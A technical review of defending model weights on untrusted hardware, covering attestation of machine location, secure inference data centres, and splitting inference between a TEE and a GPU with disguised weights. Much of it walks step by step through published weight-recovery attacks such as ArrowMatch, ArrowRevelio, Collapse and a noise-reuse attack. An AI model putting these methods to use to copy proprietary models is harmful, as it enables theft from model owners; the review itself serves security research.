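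| *Proof of Cloud* | A cloud provider, through its TPMs | Intel so far | Adds the TPM's own flaws, and each TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance, a shared registry | Independent members, by majority vote | Any with a readable identity number | Members must verify machines in person or by other costly means |

Most of the drawbacks are reported by Sakurai, whose own proposal competes with the others. Intel's method closely resembles TEE Anchor. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft, July 2026) defines a standard format for the owner's signed statement, so that a key service does not have to rely on the machine's own report of who owns it.

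All these methods suit a rented GPU, where the model owner trusts the cloud company's building but needs to know that the request comes from there. On a customer's own server, they would prove that the machine belongs to the customer, which the model owner already knew. The model owner could insist that the customer put the server in a data centre run by a third company they both trust, but then the customer's data would have to leave the customer's building, and keeping it there may have been the reason for running the model on the customer's server.

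Proof of location also does little against software attacks. An administrator at an approved cloud company could extract the root secret of a Milan processor without entering the server hall, and the chip's number would still be on the list. The number also cannot show whether someone extracted the chip's key before the data centre bought it. Sakurai leaves this to the organisation's purchasing procedures and suggests resetting a machine's attestation data when it is installed.

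### A data centre built around the model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for facilities that run trained models and protect them at SL5, the security level meant to protect against the most capable nation-states.

The design divides the facility's systems into strictly separated parts, so that an intruder who takes over one does not reach the rest. Some of the connections are data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. A simple version is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If a link can carry data into the part that holds the weights but not out of it, no software flaw can turn it into a route for stealing them. Answers still have to leave somewhere, and RAND proposes that traffic between the parts use formally verified protocols, whose design has been mathematically proven to meet its specification.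 The design also keeps features to a minimum, since each additional one gives an attacker something to exploit.

RAND believes such centres could be built now with proven technology, but the next step it recommends is detailed design and prototyping, so nobody yet knows their cost or speed. Outside connections are limited, the software is fixed and few people may enter, which would rule out most commercial services. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could in principle have one built on its own land, but the model's owner, or someone the owner trusts, would have to decide who goes in.

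## Splitting a model between a protected area and an open GPU

A secure data centre can't protect a 1.5-billion-parameter model that a company ships inside a phone app. Many phones and PCs have a TEE, but it is usually too small and too slow to run a whole language model.

Even at four bits per weight, the model would not fit in the 128 MB that the first SGX processors reserved for enclaves. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) also estimated that a GPU ran neural networks at least 50 times as fast as the TEEs of the time. A GPU with its own TEE would solve both problems, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that only NVIDIA's recent server chips have mature support for this.

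*TZ-LLM* shows that a phone can be an exception. It runs the model inside TrustZone, the TEE on Arm processors, and enlarges the protected memory when the model needs it. The phone's protected and ordinary sides take turns using the NPU, a chip for AI arithmetic. The design requires changes to the phone's system software, which app developers normally cannot make.

Most researchers have instead used split inference, in which the TEE holds the secrets and does the light operations while an unprotected GPU does the heavy multiplications. The light operations include activation functions, which change each number separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Tramèr and Boneh found that such operations made up only about 1.5 per cent of the computation in VGG16, an image classifier, so a slow TEE could handle them.

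### Slalom's masked inputs

Slalom was the first system to split inference this way. It relies on matrix multiplication being linear, which means that the result for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate results:

$$(x + r)W = xW + rW$$

The TEE chooses a random mask $r$ and calculates $rW$ in advance. When an input $x$ arrives, the TEE sends $x + r$ to the GPU and subtracts $rW$ from the answer. For example, if the weights are 3 and 5 and the input is (2, 1), the correct result is 11. With the mask (10, 20), the TEE has already calculated $rW = 130$. The GPU receives (12, 21) and returns 141, and the TEE subtracts 130 to get 11. Slalom uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so the masked input looks random. Each mask can safely be used for only one input.

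A dishonest host could return a wrong product, so Slalom also checks the GPU's work. The TEE picks a secret random vector $s$ and calculates $Ws$ in advance. When the GPU returns $y$ as the product $xW$, the TEE compares $ys$ with $x(Ws)$. A wrong product is very unlikely to pass. For a 768-by-768 matrix, this check takes 1,536 multiplications instead of the 589,824 needed to recompute $xW$.

With both the masks and the checks, Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many inputs per second as a network running entirely in an SGX enclave. That figure excludes the preparation. Calculating $rW$ takes the TEE as much work as calculating $xW$ would, so the TEE still does the slow multiplication, but in advance, when demand is low.

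Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom for services that process a customer's private data, and it hides the inputs but not the weights. The GPU needs $W$ in plain form, so a phone user could steal the model by copying it from GPU memory.

### Hiding the weights instead

Later systems kept Slalom's division of labour but disguised the weights. Zhou and colleagues describe the general scheme, in which $O(W)$ is the disguised matrix and $\mathcal{R}$ the calculation that undoes the disguise:

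$$\mathcal{R}\big(X \cdot O(W)\big) = XW$$

For each weight matrix, inference then works as follows:

1. The TEE disguises $W$ and releases $O(W)$ to the GPU's memory.
2. It sends the GPU the input $X$, which has one row of numbers for each token.
3. The GPU returns $X \cdot O(W)$.
4. The TEE recovers $XW$ and performs the light operations that lead to the next multiplication.

The recovered $XW$ has to stay in the TEE. A thief who had 768 independent rows of $X$ and the matching rows of $XW$ could solve a set of linear equations for every weight in a 768 × 768 matrix.

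The TEE may also need to check the GPU's answers, as in Slalom. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a test in which the TEE stores the correct outputs for a few inputs, then mixes those inputs in random proportions and sends the mixture to the GPU. Because the layer is linear, a correct answer must be the same mixture of the stored outputs.

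### Why a fully random mask is too expensive

The obvious disguise is to add a different random number to every weight. The GPU then receives $W + R$, where $R$ is a random matrix as large as $W$, and the TEE subtracts the effect of the mask:

$$X(W + R) - XR = XW$$

Zhou and colleagues consider this secure but useless, because calculating $XR$ in the TEE takes as much work as calculating $XW$ there without the GPU. If $X$, $W$ and $R$ are 768 × 768 matrices, either product takes 768³, or about 453 million, multiplications.

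Slalom avoids this problem by calculating $rW$ before the input arrives, since it already has the mask and the weights. Here the TEE has to multiply $X$ by the mask $R$, and it cannot do this in advance because $X$ depends on what the user types. It also cannot have the GPU compute $XR$, because anyone who has $R$ can subtract it from the disguised weights. According to Zhou and colleagues, an earlier system called ShadowNet let the GPU handle part of the information about a dense mask, which helped attackers.

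A mask with a simpler structure takes much less computation to remove. In a rank-2 mask, $R = AB^{\top}$, where $A$ and $B$ each have 768 rows and two columns. This mask still changes nearly every weight, but the TEE can first calculate $XA$, which has only two columns, and then multiply the result by $B^{\top}$. Each step takes 768 × 768 × 2 multiplications, so the total is about 2.4 million, or 1/192 of the number needed for a dense mask. If the TEE calculates at a fiftieth of the GPU's speed, removing a dense mask should take 50 times as long as the GPU's own multiplication, while removing a rank-2 mask should take about a quarter as long as that multiplication.

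### Four cheap disguises

Zhou and colleagues found that the published schemes they examined use four basic disguises. The table shows how much computation the TEE needs for recovery with the same 768 × 768 matrices.

| Disguise | What the GPU receives | How the TEE recovers $XW$ | Arithmetic in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask: changes a few weights | $W + S$, where $S$ is mostly zeros | Subtracts $XS$ | 4.5 million multiplications if $S$ changes 1% of the weights |
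| Low-rank mask: adds a product of two thin matrices | $W + AB^{\top}$ | Subtracts $(XA)B^{\top}$ | 2.4 million multiplications at rank 2 |
| Column permutation: shuffles the columns | $W\Pi$ | Puts the columns of the result back in order | None, only copying |
| Column scaling: multiplies each column by a secret number | $WD$ | Divides each column of the result by its number | 0.6 million divisions |

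Six of the seven schemes use one disguise each:

| Scheme | Disguise | How the scheme applies it | Changes the disguise over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | Alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the originals in the TEE | No |
| Magnitude | Sparse mask | Hides the largest 1% of the weights and keeps the originals in the TEE | No |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | Masks the whole matrix | Yes |
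| TransLinkGuard | Column permutation | The TEE rearranges each layer's output to match the next layer's shuffled weights | No |
| Soter | Column scaling | Multiplies all the columns by the same number | Yes |
| TSQP | Column scaling | Works on quantised models, with weights trained to look different from the originals | No |

At NNSplitter's rate, a 768 × 768 matrix would have only about 12 altered weights, so the scheme depends on choosing weights that strongly affect the model's answers.

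Owners can also combine disguises, as a scheme called ArrowCloak does. The TEE then undoes them in reverse order, and the recovery costs add up. Zhou and colleagues proved that any affordable combination of the four, however many times an owner repeats them, has the form

$$(W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $L$ is a low-rank mask. For example, shuffling the columns twice has the same effect as shuffling them once in a different order. Piling on more of the same disguises therefore doesn't produce a new kind of protection, and attackers have recovered usable models from all six schemes in the table.

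### Keeping selected layers in the TEE

Another approach keeps some layers entirely inside the TEE and gives the rest to the GPU undisguised. This avoids most of the recovery work, but the owner has to decide which layers contain the private knowledge.

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five versions of this idea. DarkneTZ kept the last layer in the TEE, Serdab the first four layers, and Magnitude the largest 1 per cent of the weights. Soter kept a random 20 per cent of the layers and scaled the others. ShadowNet kept only the activation functions and disguised the convolutional layers, which do most of the multiplications in an image classifier. Soter and ShadowNet therefore overlap with the disguises described above.

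The attacker in these tests, like the one Zhou and colleagues assume, had the public checkpoint and a small number of labels from the protected model. He built a surrogate model from the exposed layers and public weights, then trained it on the labels. Against the five schemes, his surrogates were on average 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. A model stolen with no protection was 4.24 times as accurate as the baseline. By these averages, the attacker still closed 85 to 90 per cent of the accuracy gap between the baseline and an unprotected model when some of the layers were shielded.

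Keeping more layers in the TEE makes theft harder but slows the model down. Zhang and colleagues looked for a setting that gave enough protection with the least slowdown, and found that it varied between models and datasets, so an owner would have to repeat the search for each new model. They attribute this variation to training the whole model on private data before dividing it, which may spread private knowledge to every layer.

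TEESlice divides the model before training. The GPU runs a public model whose weights stay unchanged. The owner adds small private parts called slices, trains only the slices on the private data, and then removes as many as possible without losing accuracy. All the private weights are in the slices, which run in the TEE. In its developers' tests, TEESlice protected the model as effectively as running the whole model in the TEE, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier split systems.

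TEESlice encrypts the intermediate results before sending them to the GPU, because they depend on the private slices. Slalom's masks suit this situation well, since the weights on the GPU are public and only the inputs need hiding.

TEESlice requires the owner to train the model in this form from the start. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, but *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results compared with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of images, TEESlice lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 74.68 to 71.53 per cent but raised that of the older AlexNet from 55.63 to 60.11 per cent. An owner who fine-tunes a language model with thin correction matrices already has a similar division between public and private weights, but these image tests do not measure how well TEESlice would work there.

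### How much time the split takes

Zhou and colleagues built a prototype that splits the work between an SGX-style TEE and a GPU. They timed one block of BERT-Base, a language model with 12 such blocks, on a single input of 768 tokens. Each block has a self-attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. These are the times in milliseconds with all four disguises combined:

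| Step | Self-attention | Feed-forward | Whole block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | 22.1 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| GPU arithmetic | 4.7 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Transfer between TEE and GPU | 203.0 | 118.1 | 321.1 |
| Recovery in the TEE | 318.5 | 148.7 | 467.2 |
| Total | 548.2 | 307.6 | 855.8 |

Two other combinations of disguises took 903 and 923 milliseconds. At this speed, all 12 blocks would take over ten seconds. The GPU never took more than about 6 milliseconds, so a faster one would make almost no difference.

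Much of the delay probably comes from the software. The TEE ran Python inside Occlum, a system that lets ordinary programs run in an enclave, and exchanged data with the GPU through sockets, which are meant for communication between separate programs. A 768 × 768 matrix of four-byte numbers takes 2.4 MB. Even a hundred of them would cross a server's 25 GB-per-second link in about 10 milliseconds, but the transfers took 321 milliseconds.

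Tests of a single layer also show that counting multiplications, as in the argument against dense masks, is a poor guide to this prototype's running time. Undoing a permutation took 4.1 milliseconds, although it involves no arithmetic, while undoing column scaling took 0.9 milliseconds. The GPU's entire multiplication took about 0.23 milliseconds.

Better software could remove some of these delays, but the TEE and GPU would still have to exchange data several times in every block. A 1.5-billion-parameter model like the one Zhou and colleagues attacked has 28 blocks, so six exchanges per block would mean 168 exchanges for each new token. At a tenth of a millisecond each, these would add about 17 milliseconds per token. Long texts are a further problem because the TEE has to process the attention scores, and their number grows with the square of the number of tokens.

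In the prototype, different combinations of disguises take about the same time when they run on the same software. These timings don't show how fast a phone could run a finished product. Zhou and colleagues also did not time a block running entirely in the TEE, so their figures cannot show how much time splitting saves.

### Amulet and MirageNet

Amulet, the system by Mao and colleagues, avoids most of these exchanges by leaving the disguise in place from one layer to the next. The TEE chooses random matrices $P$, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ and disguises the input as $PXQ_0$ and the first layer's weights as $Q_0^{-1}WQ_1$. When the GPU multiplies the two, $Q_0$ and its inverse cancel out:

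$$(PXQ_0)(Q_0^{-1}WQ_1) = P(XW)Q_1$$

The result is still disguised, but the next layer's weights start with $Q_1^{-1}$, so the GPU can continue without the TEE recovering anything. The TEE is needed only to disguise the input and read the final answer. These matrices are fully random, but the TEE applies them to the weights in advance, so it does not have to remove a dense mask at every layer.

Activation functions give wrong results when applied to mixed-up numbers, so Amulet temporarily replaces the random mixture with a shuffled order and hides the shuffled values in a larger matrix. The GPU applies the activation function to that matrix, then restores the mixture. This makes the model bigger, and ResNet-152, another image classifier, grew from 223 to 677 MB.

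On a laptop with an SGX processor and an NVIDIA GPU, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model. Mao and colleagues tested models up to GPT-2-xl, which has about 1.5 billion weights. They also report that Amulet ran image classifiers 8 to 9 times as fast as the TEE alone. They could not make this comparison for the language models, which did not fit in the TEE.

These times do not include preparing the fresh random material that the TEE needs for every inference. Preparing it took 0.71 seconds for BERT-base and 0.72 for the smallest GPT-2, but over four seconds for the first inference. A phone that only classifies an occasional message can do this while idle. A chatbot might need new material for every token, in which case preparing for a 200-token answer from the smallest GPT-2 would take more than two minutes.

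Mao and colleagues also claim that the disguised weights reveal no information about the originals. This cannot be strictly true of the scheme as they describe it. The random matrices always contain numbers between −1 and 1, so if all the weights in a layer were a thousand times larger, the disguised weights would be too. The disguised weights therefore reveal the overall scale of the originals. A thief could not rebuild the model from that alone, but an owner should not treat the proof as a guarantee.

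*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) works only on convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and leaves language models' attention layers to future work. A convolutional layer contains many small grids of weights called kernels. MirageNet subtracts a secret combination of random kernels from each real one, then gives the GPU the altered kernels, the random ones and some decoys, all in shuffled order. The TEE keeps the instructions for combining the results. However, the published algorithm subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer, so subtracting one altered kernel from another cancels it out.

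For AlexNet, MirageNet processed about 71 per cent as many images per second as the baseline, compared with 56 per cent for GroupCover, an earlier scheme. The baseline was also split between a TEE and a GPU, so these figures are not comparable with Amulet's, which is relative to an unprotected model. The MirageNet paper is unfinished. Its abstract gives a 16 per cent reduction in overhead, followed by a note to replace the number with the real one.

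Zheng and colleagues report that an attacker's surrogate was only 0.56 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. An attacker can always ignore the disguised weights and match the baseline, so lower accuracy mainly means that this attack used them poorly.

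## How disguised weights have been recovered

Suppose a private matrix has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). The TEE multiplies them by 2 and 5, then swaps them, so the GPU receives (15, 5) and (2, 4). The owner fine-tuned the model from a public checkpoint, which the attacker has downloaded. In that checkpoint, the matrix has the columns (1.1, 2.0) and (2.9, 1.0).

Each column can be drawn as an arrow. Scaling changes the arrow's length and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. The attacker compares directions by calculating the cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

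$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

| Disguised column | Similarity to (1.1, 2.0) | Similarity to (2.9, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| (15, 5) | 0.734 | 1.000 |
| (2, 4) | 0.999 | 0.714 |

The table shows that the columns were swapped. The attacker then shrinks each disguised column to the length of its public match and gets (2.91, 0.97) and (1.02, 2.04), which are within about 3 per cent of the private weights. Matching is easier with real matrices. Two random columns of 768 numbers are nearly perpendicular, with a typical similarity of about 0.04, so the right match stands out.

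Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, turned this idea into an attack called ArrowMatch. It works because fine-tuning changes the directions of the columns very little, which they attribute to the private model having to keep the public model's general knowledge. They reviewed eight earlier disguises and concluded that only GroupCover hides the directions. It does so by mixing columns together, which requires much more work from the TEE.

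After matching and rescaling the columns, the attacker trains the resulting model on a small number of labels collected from the private model. Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch against five schemes, using four models of the BERT, GPT-2 and ViT types (ViT is an image classifier) and seven datasets. The stolen models were on average 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times for models stolen with no protection. By these averages, the attacker closed about 96 per cent of the accuracy gap between the black-box baseline and an unprotected model.

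### Adding one vector to every column

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. The TEE scales each private column $w_i$, adds a multiple of a secret vector $v$, and shuffles the results:

$$\tilde{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

The numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$ differ from column to column, but $v$ is the same for the whole matrix. This is a rank-1 mask, so the TEE can remove it with little computation by calculating $Xv$ once and subtracting the right multiple from each column of the GPU's answer.

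Extending the example to three private columns of three entries each, (1, 2, 1), (3, 1, 2) and (−4, −3, 7), shows the effect. ArrowCloak makes $v$ from a random combination of the private columns; this example uses their sum, (0, 0, 10). With scales of 2, 5 and 1 and mask multiples of 9, 2 and 5, the GPU receives (2, 4, 92), (15, 5, 30) and (−4, −3, 57) before shuffling. If the public columns are (1.1, 2.0, 1.0), (2.9, 1.0, 2.1) and (−4.1, −2.9, 7.0), the first disguised column resembles its own public counterpart less than either of the others, so ArrowMatch would pair it with the wrong one.

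In tests by Wang and colleagues, ArrowMatch did only about 10 per cent better against ArrowCloak than against a model running entirely in the TEE. On a machine with Intel SGX, ArrowCloak cut inference time by a factor of 2.83 compared with running the whole model in the TEE.

However, the shared vector is itself a pattern. In the columns above, ArrowCloak added only to the third entry. An attacker who drops that entry is left with (2, 4), (15, 5) and (−4, −3), which match the first two entries of the public columns as well as they did in the original example. In practice, $v$ can point in any direction and the attacker does not know which, but he can look for a direction that all the columns share.

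### Finding the shared vector

Liu and colleagues published an attack of this kind, ArrowRevelio, in August 2026. For each matrix, the attacker goes through four steps:

1. He subtracts the average column and applies singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of columns varies most. The strongest direction is his estimate $\hat{u}$ of the direction of $v$.
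2. He removes the part of each column that lies along $\hat{u}$, in both the disguised and the public matrix, by multiplying with $I - \hat{u}\hat{u}^{\top}$.
3. He compares the directions of what remains and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
4. For each pair, he estimates the scale and the mask multiple and undoes them.

The first step works because $v$ combines hundreds of private columns, so it is much longer than any one of them. In the layers that Liu and colleagues measured, everything else in the matrix was at most 0.06 per cent as strong as the mask, and the estimated direction was off by no more than 0.032 degrees. They predict that the mask is even stronger relative to the rest of the matrix in wider matrices, provided that the private columns do not largely cancel out when ArrowCloak combines them.

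Liu and colleagues used the random settings from ArrowCloak's released code. ArrowRevelio needed no queries to the private model and no task data, only the disguised weights and the public checkpoint. These are the results for the three classifiers:

| Model and task | Columns matched correctly | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 100 kinds of images | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
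| BERT, film reviews | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The attack also matched 99.92 per cent of the columns in a model that outlines polyps in medical images, and all the columns in two image generators. The copy of the polyp model agreed with the original on 98.35 per cent of its output. The copied generators were less exact. In the sample emoji pictures, the main subject was the same, but accessories and backgrounds differed. Attacking all of BERT took 11.5 seconds on one machine with a 16-core processor and a GPU.

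### Using a thicker mask

ArrowRevelio cannot restore a private column completely. For the disguised column (2, 4, 92), the fourth step gives a scale of about 1.96 and the result (1.02, 2.04, 1.00). The first two entries come from the private weights, but the mask has hidden the third, so the attack fills it with the public value. Losing one direction out of 768 hardly matters to the attacker. An owner could increase the loss with a mask of higher rank, which adds a mixture of many secret vectors to each column instead of a multiple of one.

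Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with the film reviews. They also estimated how much arithmetic the TEE would need to remove the mask, as a share of the arithmetic it would need if it did all the protected multiplications itself.

| Rank of the mask | Arithmetic in the TEE | Columns matched correctly | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.53% |
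| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.05% |

At rank 512 the copy is useless because it agrees with the original only about as often as guessing would, which is about half the time when a film review is either positive or negative. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, so the owner gains nothing by splitting the model. The ranks in between are not good choices either. At 256, the TEE does half that arithmetic and the copy still agrees with the original three times out of four. A thief could probably do better than the table suggests by training the damaged copy on a few labels, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

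### The argument from Learning with Errors

ArrowCloak came with a mathematical argument for its security as well as test results. Wang and colleagues claimed that recovering its weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies many modern encryption schemes. In LWE, an attacker sees many random lists of numbers $a$. For each one he also sees the result $b$ of multiplying it with a secret list $s$ and adding a small random error $e$:

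$$b = \langle a, s \rangle + e \pmod q$$

The notation mod $q$ means that the result wraps around at $q$, as hours do at 12. Anyone could find $s$ by solving simultaneous equations if there were no errors, but cryptographers know of no efficient way to find it when the errors are present and the numbers are suitably chosen.

To base a scheme's security on LWE, its designer has to provide a reduction, a procedure that turns any LWE problem into the problem of breaking the scheme. A fast attack on the scheme would then also solve LWE, which would be very surprising. Wang and colleagues went in the opposite direction by rewriting ArrowCloak's equation to look like LWE. At best, this shows that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak, but there may be easier ways to break it. Similarly, 15 is easy to factor even though factoring is hard for very large numbers.

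Liu and colleagues found that the rewriting fails too. LWE works with whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiplied every matrix by a fixed factor and rounded. One side of their equation contains a product of two such matrices, so it is scaled by the factor twice, while the other side is scaled only once. With a factor of 256, the two sides would differ 256-fold. LWE also requires the lists $a$ to be random and the errors to be independent of them, but in ArrowCloak the lists and the errors both depend on the private weights.

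Wang and colleagues had supported their argument by checking whether the differences between public and private weights follow a bell curve, as errors in LWE often do. When Liu and colleagues repeated the check, all 73 of BERT's protected layers passed, but only 39 of GPT-2's 48 and one of ViT's 48 did. ArrowRevelio still matched every column in BERT, so passing the check did not protect the layers. Liu and colleagues also cite *MOSAIC*, a preprint from July 2026 by Chiang and others, which found a flaw in the LWE argument but did not try to recover any weights. A scheme can be secure even if its proof is wrong, so it took a working attack to show that this one was insecure.

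### Comparing several versions of the same weights

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio were each built for particular disguises. Zhou and colleagues designed Collapse, an attack published in September 2026, to work on any practical combination of the four low-overhead disguises. All such combinations can be written as $(W + S + L)D\Pi$, so an attack that works on this form does not have to be redesigned for each one.

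Collapse exploits the common precaution of renewing a system's random settings every few rounds, which is meant to stop an attacker from gathering information about any one disguise for long. The underlying weights stay the same, so someone who records several disguised versions of a matrix can compare them. Zhou and colleagues point out that frequent renewal can therefore make theft easier.

The attacker first works out which columns in two versions come from the same private column. He picks $k$ columns from each version and counts the independent directions they span together. If both sets come from the same $k$ private columns, the count is $k + 2r$, where $r$ is the rank of the mask. Each column in the second set that has no match in the first adds one. With 32 columns from each version and masks of rank 2, a count of 36 means the sets match completely, and 37 means one column is wrong.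 He can put both versions in the same order by swapping columns one at a time.

To separate the masks from the weights, he then takes two groups of columns, each made up of a different set of private columns as they appear in both versions. Each group spans its own private columns and the two masks, so the groups share only the masks' directions. Removing those directions also removes part of the private weights, as in ArrowRevelio. He recovers the missing part from a second pair of versions with different masks.

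Only after this does he need the public checkpoint, which he uses to find the original order and scale of the columns and to spot entries that a sparse mask has changed. Finally, he trains the model on up to 1 per cent of the task data. Zhou and colleagues report these average accuracies over ten combinations of model and task:

| Disguise | Accuracy of the stolen model |
|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 90.5% |
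| LoRO | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| All four disguises together | 90.0% |
| *Black-box baseline* | 62.5% |
| *Full access to the private weights* | 91.1% |

The attacker closed between 96 and 98 per cent of the gap, and no result was more than three percentage points below full access. The disguises do stop a thief who doesn't try to undo them. Models trained directly from the disguised weights reached only about 40 per cent, worse than the baseline.

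LoRO, like ArrowCloak, looked safe until someone designed an attack for its kind of mask. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues found a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and designed a low-rank mask to remove it. They reported that an attacker's accuracy against LoRO was 0.94 times a reference value, apparently the black-box baseline, compared with at least 3.37 times for other schemes. Under the Collapse attack, the figure for LoRO was 1.45.

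The general claim has limits. The proof covers only the common form. The evidence that an attacker can break that form comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which used particular settings. The method for separating the masks needs six independent directions for each unit of rank, so in a matrix with 768 rows it works only up to rank 128. An owner could use a higher rank, but Liu and colleagues estimate that the TEE would then do more than a quarter of the arithmetic. The tests also reduced each scheme to its formula. TSQP's formula leaves out the special training of the weights, so the result for the complete system is less certain.

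Zhou and colleagues did not test Collapse on Amulet or GroupCover, two disguises outside the family. Amulet mixes all the columns with dense random matrices. GroupCover mixes columns that are close to one another, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that this is a weakness. Since the private columns resemble the public ones, an attacker could use the checkpoint to guess which columns GroupCover mixed.

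### A disguise that mixes columns

Collapse works because each disguised column still comes from a single private column. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose two additional disguises. One replaces each pair of columns with two combinations of them. For the private columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), the TEE might release their sum, (4, 3), and twice the first plus three times the second, (11, 7). Neither points in the direction of a public column. The TEE can undo this with little computation, because three times (4, 3) minus (11, 7) gives back (1, 2).

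The other new disguise does the same to the rows and changes the input to match. With all the disguises in place, the GPU receives

$$M_X^{-1}(W + S + L)M_W$$

and multiplies it by the altered input $XM_X$. The matrices $M_X$ and $M_W$ do the mixing. They contain so few non-zero numbers that a block of BERT took about as long to run as it did with ArrowCloak.

Against this extended disguise, Collapse produced models with an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent over nine combinations of model and task, about the same as the black-box baseline's 62.4. Individual results ranged widely, from 0.78 to 1.31 times the baseline. As with MirageNet, a ratio below 1 does not count in the defence's favour, because the attacker can use the baseline model instead. An attacker who uses the better of the two models for each task averages 65.6 per cent. The highest ratio comes from the film-review task, where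 the baseline was barely better than chance, so it may be weak evidence about the disguise.

More seriously, Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse unchanged, although it looks for single columns that the new disguise no longer contains. They acknowledge this, claim no formal guarantee, and leave adapted attacks to future work. If the owner mixed only columns, an attacker could compare each disguised column with every pair of public columns. A matrix with 768 columns has 294,528 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Mixing the rows as well blocks this simple search, but an attacker might find a way to undo the row mixing first. ArrowCloak also reduced attackers to nearly the black-box level in its designers' tests, but it was broken about a year later.

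In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues write that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow because they require frequent exchanges with the TEE, while the efficient ones are insecure. They propose a framework meant to be both secure and efficient.

### Reusing noise prepared in advance

TransLinkGuard shuffles the columns of the weights, and the TEE has to shuffle the numbers it sends to the GPU in the same way. To hide the order, the TEE first adds random noise $m$ to the numbers, as Slalom does, and later subtracts the noise's effect, $mW$, from the GPU's result.

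Calculating $mW$ for fresh noise is slow. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026) measured this for LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on a server with Intel SGX. With fresh noise, the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds. The alternative is to prepare a few noise vectors and their effects when the program starts, then mix them in new random proportions for each input. With ten prepared vectors, the first token took 3.61 seconds.

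The TEE's noise is always a mix of the same ten vectors, so it stays within ten directions. The attacker can find these directions because he controls the GPU, which supplies the TEE's input at this point. He sends in zeros about a dozen times and gets back pure noise, from which he calculates the ten directions and a filter that removes them. Next he sends a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. The filtered result shows where the TEE moved the 1. After 14,336 such inputs, one for each position, he knows the complete shuffle for the layer and can put the weights back in order.

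The attack took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. Preparing more vectors helps little, because the attacker only has to send a few more zeros. A TEE with 128 MB of memory can hold at most 56 vectors for this model.

This attacker feeds false data to the TEE, whereas Wang, Liu, Zhou and their colleagues all assume one who lets the software run correctly and only watches. Soter and TSQP try to catch such tampering by checking the GPU's work, but their checks have the same flaw, since the test inputs are random mixtures of ten stored ones. The attacker records two batches of the data sent to the GPU and calculates which directions they have in common, which are those of the test inputs. He can then recognise each test, answer it correctly and falsify everything else.

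The speed measurements come from real hardware, but the researchers ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols. For the attack on the checks, they also generated the genuine inputs at random. Inputs from a real model may be more alike, which would make the test inputs harder to pick out.

### How far the results reach

Wang and colleagues presented ArrowMatch at USENIX Security 2025, a peer-reviewed conference, whereas ArrowRevelio, Collapse and the attack on precomputed noise are available as preprints. Peer review matters less for an attack than for a defence, which has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet. An attack has to succeed only once, and others can check it by running it. Zhou and colleagues have published their code for this purpose.

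Collapse was tested on models with up to 1.54 billion weights, about the size of the model in the phone app, and ArrowRevelio was tested on smaller language models. Neither attack has been shown to work on a model with 70 billion weights, but size alone is unlikely to stop either one. ArrowRevelio's running time grows with the cube of the matrix's width, so a matrix 8,192 columns wide would take roughly three minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Most of the tests used classifiers, and none measured how well a stolen chat model would answer open questions.

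ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all depend on having the right public checkpoint. Liu and colleagues tested the wrong one by attacking a disguised GPT-2 using an independently trained model of the same architecture. ArrowRevelio matched 0.09 per cent of the columns, about as many as guessing would, and the recovered model was right 51.83 per cent of the time on a task with two possible answers. The attacker can detect a wrong checkpoint by measuring, for each disguised column, how far the best match is ahead of the second best. The average lead was 0.805 with the right checkpoint and 0.009 with the wrong one, so he can try several candidates and keep the one that fits.

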